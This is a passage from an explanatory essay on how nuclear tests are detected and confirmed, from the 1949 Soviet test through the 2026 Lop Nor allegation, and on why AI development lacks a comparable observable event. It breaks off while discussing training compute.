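# The absence of a test-explosion equivalent in AI development

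## What does a nuclear test tell other states, and how do they detect it?

A nuclear test is the detonation of a nuclear device to learn or show whether it works. The explosion shakes the ground, the sea or the air and often releases radioactive material. Other states can record these effects thousands of kilometers away, work out when and roughly where the explosion happened, and usually conclude which government was responsible. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no obvious counterpart. Developers make AI systems more capable by running calculations in data centers and changing software, and neither activity has to produce a signal that outsiders can detect.

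The difference matters because proposals for deterrence and arms control in AI often borrow from the nuclear age. Many assume that a government would know when a rival had reached a threshold, meaning a level of capability that should change what the government does. A nuclear test can serve as the confirming event, a single occurrence that outsiders can observe and that shows the rival has crossed the threshold. The first Soviet test, in 1949, is the best-documented example, and it shows how much work confirmation could take.

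### The Soviet test of 1949

After 1945, American intelligence agencies tried to estimate when the United States would lose its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In July 1949 an interagency committee judged that the Soviet Union might test a bomb as early as mid-1950 but would most probably do so in mid-1953, according to a collection of declassified records edited by Burr (2009). *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) circulated the same projection on August 24. Five days later the Soviet Union exploded its first device at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan.

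The analysts had some good evidence. A State Department cover note to the July estimate mentions proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. But the forecast relied heavily on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and the analysts trusted the surveys over contrary evidence. From early 1947 they knew that a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure is used to separate uranium metal from ore, and the quantity implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Steury shows that the analysts recognized this but discounted it because the estimated ore reserves could not support a program of that size. In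 fact, Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

The monitoring network that corrected the error had only just come into operation. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, discovered that nobody was watching for foreign tests. That December an advisory panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, expressed "grave doubts" that the means to detect them existed. The Air Force tried three methods during American tests in the Pacific in 1948. Listening for sound and ground tremors gave disappointing results, but collecting debris from the air worked well, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. By the spring of 1949, weather planes with paper filters mounted outside were flying regular routes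 downwind of the Soviet Union.

On September 3 one of these planes, a WB-29, flew from Japan to Alaska and exposed a filter for three hours at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka peninsula. On the ground, a radiation counter measured 85 counts a minute from the filter, above the alert level of 50. Northrup and Rock, in an insiders' account for the CIA's classified journal, write that the Air Force had lowered that level from 100 only a month earlier. The first filter would not have triggered an alert at the old level, but a second filter from the same flight, at 153, would have. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all turned out to have natural causes. A chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing in the Washington analysis center still gave 1953 as the most likely year for a Soviet test.

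The Air Force then sent up every plane it could. Its 92 special flights from September 3 to 16 collected more than 500 radioactive samples between Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles. By the early morning of September 7, laboratory staff had found isotopes that only nuclear fission produces, so the source was either a bomb or a reactor accident.

Dating the debris separated them. Fission creates a known mix of radioactive isotopes, and each decays at its own fixed rate. Ten days after an explosion about 8 percent of the molybdenum-99 remains, for instance, but about 58 percent of the barium-140. If a chemist measures the ratio R of two isotopes in a sample, and knows the ratio R₀ at the moment of fission and the decay constants λ₁ and λ₂, then the age of the sample is

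t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂).

Tracerlab, a small Boston company under contract to the Air Force, repeated this for several isotopes and compared their apparent formation dates. A reactor makes fission products over weeks or months, so their dates disagree, whereas a bomb makes them all in an instant. The dates from the Soviet samples agreed. Invention & Technology credits Tracerlab with estimating the time of the explosion to within an hour, but the Air Force gave the Secretary of Defense a more cautious range of August 26 to 29.

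The debris also contained both plutonium and uranium-238, which pointed to a design with a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, much like the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Other teams detected the debris independently. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, by Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, describes how the Naval Research Laboratory collected rain from clean aluminum roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, concentrated the particles in it and found fresh fission products, probably no older than August 24. British planes picked up the same air mass over the Atlantic. The seismic and acoustic records showed nothing at first, but a later re-examination found weak acoustic signals at two stations. Analysts used them to determine the location and a yield of about 20 kilotons (the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT).

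An essay in Cabinet (2009) complains that popular accounts make this detection work sound too simple, and compares it to dusting for fingerprints on an enormous scale. By September 14 the laboratory results had persuaded about 95 percent of the experts that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, sided with the other 5 percent. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, shows that officials had foreseen this problem. They asked Vannevar Bush, who had led American military science during the war, to chair a panel whose judgment both the military and the Commission would accept. On September 19 the panel unanimously found the evidence "consistent with" an atomic explosion on August 29. The next day President Harry Truman was still not certain that the Russians had the bomb, and a CIA office issued a paper repeating mid-1953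 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Wellerstein (2021) writes in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* that Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery quiet to avoid panic at home and among allies. The British had just devalued the pound, and the United Nations was in session. Advisers argued that some 300 people already knew and that a leak was inevitable. Truman gave in on September 23. In his statement, preserved by the Truman Library (1949), he announced "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union within recent weeks, but did not say that the Soviet Union had exploded a weapon. Hewlett and Duncan think this wording may reflect his remaining doubts.

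Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst, draws on this episode in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Rehman argues that governments are unlikely to have an equivalent of the paper filters when someone deploys the first artificial superintelligence, a system that would surpass humans in every intellectual field. Neither side would have good enough intelligence to tell when the threshold had been reached, and recognition would come slowly and in stages. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have drawn a similar contrast between the visible bomb and AI. Rehman supports the point with two surprises, the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These show that rivals are bad at forecasting each other's progress, but not that they would fail to detect an achievement, since anyone with a suitable radio could pick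 up Sputnik once it was in orbit. The 1949 case supports Rehman better because the forecast from uranium supplies was wrong by almost four years, and it took a physical trace, found within three weeks of the explosion, to overturn it. Rehman claims that governments would have only the forecast for AI, without a physical trace to correct it.

### How the world listens for tests now

The International Monitoring System is the permanent successor to the improvised network of 1949. It was created under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, and it already operates although the treaty has not entered into force. The CTBTO (2026), the organization in Vienna that runs the system, reports that more than 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities are working and that its annual budget is about $130 million. By mid-2025, 301 of the 321 monitoring stations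 were installed, and 292 of those were certified (CTBTO, 2025). The stations use four technologies because the energy from an explosion takes different paths depending on whether it occurs underground, underwater or in the air.

Seismic stations, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary, record waves in the ground. They matter most today because every nuclear test this century took place underground. Seismologists work out where and when an explosion happened from the times its waves reach several stations, and they estimate its power from the size of the waves. They can tell most explosions from earthquakes because the two produce different waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and more of the energy goes into sideways motion and slow waves along the surface.

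Sound travels so well in the deep ocean that 11 hydroacoustic stations are enough to cover the world's seas. Six use underwater microphones. The other five are on land, usually on steep islands, and record the tremor a sound wave causes when it strikes the coast.

Sixty infrasound stations monitor the atmosphere for explosions by measuring changes in air pressure too slow for humans to hear. Volcanoes and meteors produce similar waves, so an infrasound record alone is weak evidence of a nuclear test.

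None of these three methods can show that an explosion was nuclear, since a large enough chemical explosion makes the same kinds of wave. The system relies instead on 80 radionuclide stations, which draw air through filters, much as the WB-29 did, to detect fission products. Sixteen laboratories support them. Forty of the stations are also meant to detect noble gases, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*, a conference abstract. Gases such as radioactive xenon do not react with rock, so they can seep out of an underground test that traps every solid particle. This method is slow because the wind can take days or weeks to carry the material to a station, and analysts then have to trace the air's path backward with weather models.

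Data from all the stations go to a center in Vienna. Within hours of a suspected test, every government that has signed the treaty (currently 188) receives the event's location, time, depth and magnitude. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* notes that the system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The system needs no access to the country concerned. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) cites it as the case of "entirely remote" verification, at the opposite end from arms treaties that needed intrusive inspections. The test-ban treaty also allows on-site inspections, but only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by nine more states.

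### From magnitude to yield

Seismic data also indicate how powerful a device was. Seismologists measure the body-wave magnitude, written mb, from the height of the compression waves that reach distant stations through the Earth's interior. They then compare it with past explosions of known yield. A standard relation, which comes from Soviet underground tests in the hard rock near Semipalatinsk, is

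mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Solving for the yield gives Y = 10^((mb − 4.45) / 0.75).

North Korea's first test, in October 2006, registered a magnitude of 4.1 on the monitoring system. The exponent is then −0.35 / 0.75, or about −0.47, and the yield is about 0.34 kilotons. The US Geological Survey measured 4.3, which gives 0.63 kilotons. Both results are consistent with American intelligence's announcement at the time that the yield was below one kiloton. For the sixth test, in September 2017, the monitoring system measured 6.1, which gives about 160 kilotons, the same as the Japanese defense ministry's estimate. The Geological Survey's 6.3 gives about 290. South Korea's weather agency measured only 5.7, which gives 46 kilotons, and the South Korean government estimated about 50. Independent analysts at the website 38 North estimated roughly 250.

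Although stations all over the world recorded the explosion, published estimates of its yield differed by a factor of five. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, so an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by more than a third, and magnitudes from different networks often disagree by more than that. The constant 4.45 also holds only for a certain kind of site. The Earth's interior beneath the Nevada test site absorbs more of the wave, so the same device would register a lower magnitude there. Deeper burial or softer rock also changes the magnitude. Nobody outside North Korea knows the yield of any test at its site, so outside analysts cannot calibrate the formula for it. Despite the spread, the estimates established what most governments needed to know, which was that the 2017 device was hundreds of times as powerful as North Korea's first and far more powerful than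 the bombs of 1945.

### Five things a test supplies

"Detecting a test" covers several kinds of knowledge, which arrive by different means and not always together. The history above suggests five.

1. A physical signal that no one can suppress. A government can hide its preparations and deny the result, but it cannot keep all the energy of a nuclear explosion at the site. The Soviet Union kept its first test secret, and a filter over the Pacific caught the debris five days later. Somebody still has to be listening, and careful burial can make the signal fainter.

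2. Proof that the device works. Before August 1949 American analysts argued about ore reserves and heavy water. Afterward they could stop. The proof covers the device and nothing more: according to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

3. A date. The isotopes in 1949 placed the explosion within a few days, and seismic stations now do so within seconds. A government that knows the date can judge how long its rival has had to build on the success, and which of its own forecasts were wrong.

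4. An author. Weather records led back from the Pacific to the Asian mainland, where only one state could have built a bomb. Seismic waves from an underground test lead to a spot on the map, normally inside the territory of the state that carried it out. A test at sea or high in the air would be harder to pin on anyone.

5. Common knowledge. In the sense that philosophers and game theorists use, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

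Common knowledge is the least obvious of the five, and in 1949 the explosion did not create it. By the middle of September the Soviet government and most of the American experts on the case knew that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. But Moscow did not know that Washington knew, or even that the United States had a system for detecting tests, until Truman announced the test. Burr thinks the announcement probably stunned the Soviet leadership, which had wanted secrecy so as not to spur the American program. Members of Congress now expected a response, the Commission's divisions drew up proposals to expand production, and within months Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Officials could hardly have built public support for such steps on a secret laboratory report that the Secretary of Defense did not believe. Today the data center in Vienna creates some of this common knowledge by sending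 the same figures to every signatory, each of which knows that the others have them.

Not every nuclear power supplied all five, and some built arsenals without any confirmed test. The list is still a useful standard of comparison for AI, because a substitute for a test explosion might provide only some of the five.

### Basic terms in AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers. A training run sets the weights. The computer makes a prediction from a piece of data, such as the next word in a text, measures the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or use a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for the compute needed to train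 a language model is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks. The finished weights are an ordinary computer file, which its owner can copy, alter or move to another building. Frontier developers are the organizations that train the most capable models, at present mostly private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

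## Were nuclear thresholds always marked by a clear explosion?

The first Soviet test, in 1949, was close to an ideal confirming event, but much of nuclear history was less clear. Governments have argued for years, and in one case for decades, over whether a signal came from a nuclear explosion. Several countries built weapons without any test that outsiders could confirm. Other governments often worked out roughly what was happening anyway, which makes these cases a better guide to AI than the Soviet test.

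### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to study how governments could police a ban on nuclear tests. Only one underground test had taken place by then, so they had little data to work from on such tests. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect 90 percent of underground tests of five kilotons or more, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

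Detecting a tremor is easier than explaining it, however. The same scientists estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would produce signals that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion deep underground. That comes to between two and eight doubtful cases a month, by the count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*

Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by visiting the site and looking for fresh drilling or radioactive gas, but the Soviet government regarded such visits as a cover for espionage. By early 1963 the two sides were arguing about how many inspections to allow each year. The US government had lowered its demand to ten and then to seven, as The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* recounted that March, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. William Foster, the chief American arms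 control official, complained to Soviet diplomats in January that their government had not accepted more than three since 1959, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have given anything like certainty. Suppose that 20 doubtful tremors occurred on Soviet territory in a year and that one was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 15 percent chance of including the right site, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both inspection numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. In April, according to a press report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), the American and British ambassadors in Moscow proposed a compromise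 of 30 inspections over seven years. The compromise failed. The treaty that the three governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could confirm from outside. It did not ban underground tests, which they could not confirm that way.

### The flash of 1979

American Vela satellites watched for violations of the new treaty by looking for the two flashes of light that a nuclear explosion produces in the air. The fireball brightens as it grows, then its shock front turns opaque and hides the hot interior. A fraction of a second later, the front clears and the light returns. Wright and De Geer (2017) explain in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* that the second flash lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of the energy. They argue that natural events might imitate the brightness or the timing of the flashes, but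 not both.

On September 22, 1979, both light sensors on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash somewhere over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that a panel of scientists working for the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. But Air Force planes found no radioactive debris, a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater proved to be a false alarm, and seismic records did not support the finding. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life. Two other Vela satellites detected nothing, though clouds may have blocked their view or any explosion may have been outside it.

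The White House appointed a second panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its main objection was that the two sensors' readings drifted apart during the second flash. If the light comes from far away, each reading on one sensor should always correspond to the same reading on the other, as it did during the first flash, so the drift suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a small meteoroid had struck Vela 6911 and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors. In May 1980 it concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion."

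Wright and De Geer find this unconvincing. Most of the fragments would have flown away from the sensors' field of view, and the panel offered no model of how the collision could produce such a signal. The sensors' readings also drifted apart during a confirmed French test in 1974, although later in the flash. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with 12 earlier explosions, but had cut off each of those records where such drift normally begins. In a companion paper, De Geer and Wright (2018) cite further evidence from traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep and from underwater sound recordings. The US Naval Research Laboratory had already located the source of the sound near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands.

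Politics made the scientific question harder to settle. Israel was a leading suspect, possibly with South African help, and President Jimmy Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt six months before the flash. A finding that Israel had tested a bomb could have wrecked the treaty. Burr and Cohen quote a defense intelligence official who called the Ruina report a "whitewash, due to political considerations." They also report that the physicist Richard Garwin gave two-to-one odds in October 1979 that the flash was nuclear, then joined the Ruina panel and signed the opposite conclusion. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test.

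The later evidence favors a nuclear explosion, but no government has admitted to one. The satellite recorded the exact time of the event but not who was responsible. Officials who privately believed it was a test could still say in public that nothing had happened, so the detection did not create common knowledge.

### India and North Korea

India exploded three nuclear devices in the Rajasthan desert on May 11, 1998, and announced two more explosions on May 13. Seismologists around the world recorded the May 11 explosions, but nobody outside India found a trace of the later two, even in the records of a station at Nilore, Pakistan, about 740 kilometers away. The Indian government said their yields were a few hundred tons. A half-kiloton explosion in hard rock should register a magnitude of about 4.2, which the station could easily have detected. Indian scientists answered that they had buried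 the devices in sand, which absorbs much of the energy, but many outside analysts concluded that the true yields were far lower.

Even the larger explosions did not prove everything the government claimed. It said the May 11 tests had included a hydrogen bomb and had a total yield of nearly 60 kilotons. The US Geological Survey measured a magnitude of 5.2, which is equivalent to 10 kilotons under the standard relation between magnitude and yield. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped direct the tests, said publicly that the hydrogen bomb had largely failed. Nobody doubted, though, that India could build a fission bomb, which was the threshold that mattered to its neighbors.

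North Korea's second test, in May 2009, was ambiguous in a different way. The monitoring system measured a magnitude of about 4.5, equivalent to a little over one kiloton. Stations had picked up radioactive xenon after the first, weaker test in 2006, but nobody reported any radioactive trace of the second. A well-sealed tunnel can hold the gas, so its absence proves little. The waves looked like those of an explosion and came from almost the same place as in 2006, and imitating them would have required more than a thousand tons of chemical explosive inside a mountain. Even so, the political scientist Jacques Hymans points out in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* (2010) that American intelligence would say only that the explosion was "probably" nuclear. Hymans also notes that yields below about six kilotons have historically left doubts about whether a device worked properly.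 India's first test, in 1974, may have reached only two to four kilotons, and India's own scientists wanted another test before they relied on the design.

### The tremor near Lop Nor

On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test-ban treaty, which China has signed but not ratified. DiNanno said that China had hidden the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle it. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

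Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details on February 17. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from China's test site at Lop Nor, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring system, had at first said that it detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On the day Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO (2026) added that its stations had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, and that nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. Its published coordinates for the events are about 60 kilometers apart, though locations for such weak events are imprecise. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless"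 and a pretext for new American tests. China's ambassador in Vienna cited the CTBTO's first statement in China's defense, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the waves resembled those of an explosion. But it said that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

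The standard relation between seismic magnitude and yield shows why the evidence was so limited. The middle column below gives the magnitudes it predicts for explosions in hard rock. In a large enough cavity, the gas expands before pushing on the walls, so the rock springs back instead of cracking or being crushed, and less energy goes into seismic waves. If the cavity reduces the explosion's apparent yield by a factor of D, the magnitude falls by 0.75 log₁₀ D. The right-hand column assumes that D is 40.

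| Yield | Magnitude in hard rock | Magnitude with decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.00 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.25 |
| 500 tons | 4.22 | 3.02 |
| 100 tons | 3.70 | 2.50 |
| 10 tons | 2.95 | 1.75 |

A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarizes, gives a range of factors from 20 to 40 for rock. The record is 70, in a salt dome. China's known underground tests at Lop Nor took place in granite and other rock.

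Taken literally, the relation converts a magnitude of 2.75 to about five tons. Ben Dando, who heads seismology at NORSAR, told Brumfiel that the tremor would correspond to perhaps tens of tons, or to hundreds of tons and possibly a kiloton if China had used a cavity. His lower estimate still exceeds five tons, which is not surprising because the relation comes from much larger explosions. The tremor is therefore consistent with a yield anywhere from a few tons to a kiloton, or with no nuclear explosion.

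Small earthquakes and mine blasts add to the difficulty. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each full step down in magnitude, and fewer stations record each one. Stations across central Asia recorded a magnitude 4.8 tremor near Lop Nor in 2022, and Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, could show that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. The alleged 2020 test had a magnitude of only 2.75, which left analysts little to compare. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the monitoring system's routine bulletin for the region is complete only above a magnitude of about 4. Kitov searched three days of raw data around the alleged test for waves that matched those of known earlier events, and found 30 events where the bulletin listed one.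 Most occurred at hours that suggest mining and other industry. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

The CTBTO puts the level at which its system can identify a nuclear test at roughly 500 tons. The level is lower at known test sites, where analysts have records of past explosions for comparison; a 2020 report that Liang cites puts it at a few tons or less. But the treaty bans every explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026), a yield above a few tens of grams of TNT shows that such a reaction took place. A violation that small would be about ten million times weaker than the explosions the system can reliably identify.

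How much this gap matters depends on who is testing. The National Academies report found that explosions below 100 tons are useful mainly for safety tests and for developing simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton can help improve more advanced designs. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and had carried out 45 tests by 1996, so a secret test in 2020 would have helped it refine a known arsenal. A country building its first bomb would find it much harder to stay below the detection level, because it would have to predict both the yield of an untried device and how the cavity would perform.

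Governments still take the uncertainty seriously. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had been quietly holding talks with China amid doubts about its compliance (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*, 2026). That autumn, the US government blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled nuclear test and learn how to recognize one (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026).

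### Arsenals without a test

Nobody had tested the first nuclear weapon used in war. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of enriched uranium down a gun barrel into another, and its designers were confident it would work. They tested only the more difficult plutonium design, in New Mexico three weeks before the attack. Mian (2016) takes the Hiroshima bomb as evidence that a test ban cannot stop a government from acquiring a first weapon. Hymans replies in effect that the New Mexico test still mattered, because without it American leaders would not have believed they had a bomb to use. A committee of Japanese physicists had badly misjudged the American program, concluding in 1943 that even the United States would probably not manage to build a bomb during the war.

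Israel is the clearest case of a lasting arsenal without a confirmed test. Hymans dates its first usable weapons to 1973 or possibly 1967, and writes that American intelligence learned of them very soon afterward. But knowing the weapons existed did not reveal how many there were or how advanced they were. In 1976 a CIA official estimated that Israel had 10 to 20 weapons. Ten years later Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at the Dimona nuclear complex, gave photographs to a British newspaper, and the experts it consulted inferred an arsenal of 100 to 200. Some of the difference was real growth, but Burr and Cohen write that Vanunu's revelations apparently surprised even American specialists.

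Foreign governments detected South Africa's test preparations but missed the bombs it later built. In August 1977 the Soviet Union discovered what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American intelligence soon confirmed it. Both governments feared an imminent test, but South Africa did not yet have enough enriched uranium for a bomb and had planned only a trial without a nuclear core. It then built six complete devices in secret. Records collected by the National Security Archive (2006) show that American intelligence could not penetrate the program. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the number of devices in March 1993, after the government had dismantled them.

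American officials also knew a good deal about Pakistan's program before its first tests, in May 1998. From 1985, a US law allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989 while evidence of a weapon mounted, and Bush stopped in October 1990. Because Pakistan had not yet tested a weapon, the White House could choose when to admit what its analysts believed. Hymans thinks any usable arsenal Pakistan had before 1998 was very small.

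In all three countries the usual error was a false negative: observers failed to notice that a country had crossed a threshold, or how far past it the country had gone. North Korea also led to a false positive. In November 1993 an American intelligence estimate gave better than even odds that North Korea already had one or two nuclear weapons, and by 2002 the CIA was presenting their existence to Congress as its settled assessment. Documents that North Korea handed over in 2008 indicated that it had taken no plutonium from its reactor before 1992, so it could not have made those weapons. Both errors occurred in Iraq. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) recounts that international inspectors largely missed a big secret program that came to light in 1991. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of a program that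 no longer existed.

### When does a country count as a nuclear power?

These cases led to a dispute over where to draw the line. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 draws it at a test explosion, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1967. Since about 1990 many officials and analysts have looked instead at whether a country has a "significant quantity" of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

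Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, argued for the earlier line. He reasoned that if a government can turn its material into a weapon within days, no warning will arrive in time, so other governments must treat it as though it already has the weapon. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, called such countries "virtual" nuclear weapon states. He answered "What's the difference?" when asked in 2004 whether North Korea had made its plutonium into bombs or only into weapon-grade fuel.

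Hymans thinks the difference is large. Inspectors and satellites can miss fissile material much more easily than an explosion, so estimates of it leave more room for guesswork and political pressure. Turning the material into a bomb is also harder than Wohlstetter assumed. North Korea's 2006 device yielded less than a kiloton, the weakest first test by any country. Washington had credited the country with working weapons for the previous decade. A lower threshold might even encourage proliferation, since weak governments could claim nuclear status easily and countries such as Japan could acquire it without deciding to.

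Hymans therefore keeps the test as the main indicator but asks which governments are likely to skip it. Skipping it preserves surprise, which military organizations tend to value more than civilian ones do. Of the ten countries that had tested or deployed nuclear weapons by 2010, all four with civilian-run programs tested first. Only three of the six with military-run programs clearly did (the exceptions were Israel, Pakistan and South Africa). This is weak evidence, because three exceptions placed at random among the ten countries would all land in the military group one time in six. The pattern also depends on the flash of 1979. If that was a South African test, only two exceptions remain. If Israel took part, Hymans acknowledges that the best example of an untested arsenal largely disappears.

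Later events have weakened parts of the argument. Hymans doubted American claims that North Korea was enriching uranium, but in November 2010, ten months after the article appeared, North Korean officials showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. Hymans also argued that modern monitoring has made secret tests impossible. This is plausible for a first test of a kiloton or more, but the dispute over Lop Nor shows that the claim is too strong for smaller ones.

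Governments have also been unwilling to wait for a test. President Barack Obama's red line was an Iranian weapon, while Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's was the capability to make one (Hymans and Gratias, *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*). More recently, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that enriching uranium to 60 percent makes a country "in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state" (Levite and Dalton, *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*). In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, although Iran had never tested a weapon.

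The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. A government that waits for a test will seldom raise a false alarm, but it may learn of a rival's bomb too late to prevent it. Acting once a rival has fissile material gives the government more time, but it must accept that it will sometimes attack or punish a country that had no bomb.

### What monitors had besides the test

Outsiders could follow untested programs as well as they did because every nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Highly enriched uranium requires enrichment plants, and plutonium requires reactors and chemical separation plants, all of which are expensive and hard to hide. Allison and Herzog explain that final assembly can take place in a small laboratory, so monitoring has long focused on how the material is produced.

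Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. If a lump is too small, neutrons escape through its surface faster than fission replaces them, and the chain reaction dies out. A bare sphere can sustain a chain reaction with about 50 kilograms of uranium-235 or about 10 kilograms of plutonium. Good design lowers the amount. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, less than the IAEA's significant quantity, and some critics think the agency's figures are much too high. But no design brings the amount near zero, and the minimum does not shrink every year as engineers gain experience. Monitors of AI would need to know whether compute, the closest counterpart to fissile material, has a similar minimum.

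A government's stock of nuclear material is weak evidence of how many weapons it has built. The United States at times produced more material than its forces needed, and Open Nuclear Network (2026) warns against inferring the size or purpose of North Korea's arsenal from its material alone.

Governments that wanted to end such doubts could carry out a test. Pakistan did so 15 days after India's last announced explosion. After North Korea's first attempt in 2006, many experts were convinced that its bomb did not work. North Korea responded with five more tests, the last of which was hundreds of times as powerful as the first.

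## How do AI systems gain capability, and what does each route leave visible?

A large training run is AI's closest counterpart to making fissile material. But developers can also make a system more capable after that run, and most ways of doing so take far fewer chips and much less time. Capability depends on the model's weights, how much compute the system spends on a task, and the software around the model, and a developer can change each of these separately.

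### Large pre-training runs

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run. More compute lets a developer use more weights and more data, which shrinks the model's errors in a fairly regular way. But the returns diminish, so developers have to keep multiplying the compute to make steady progress. According to The New York Times' *What are data centers doing?* (2026), as cited in Parekh's *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (2026), OpenAI used 18 quintillion calculations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) to train its first GPT model in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

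Some of this growth comes from more and faster chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days.

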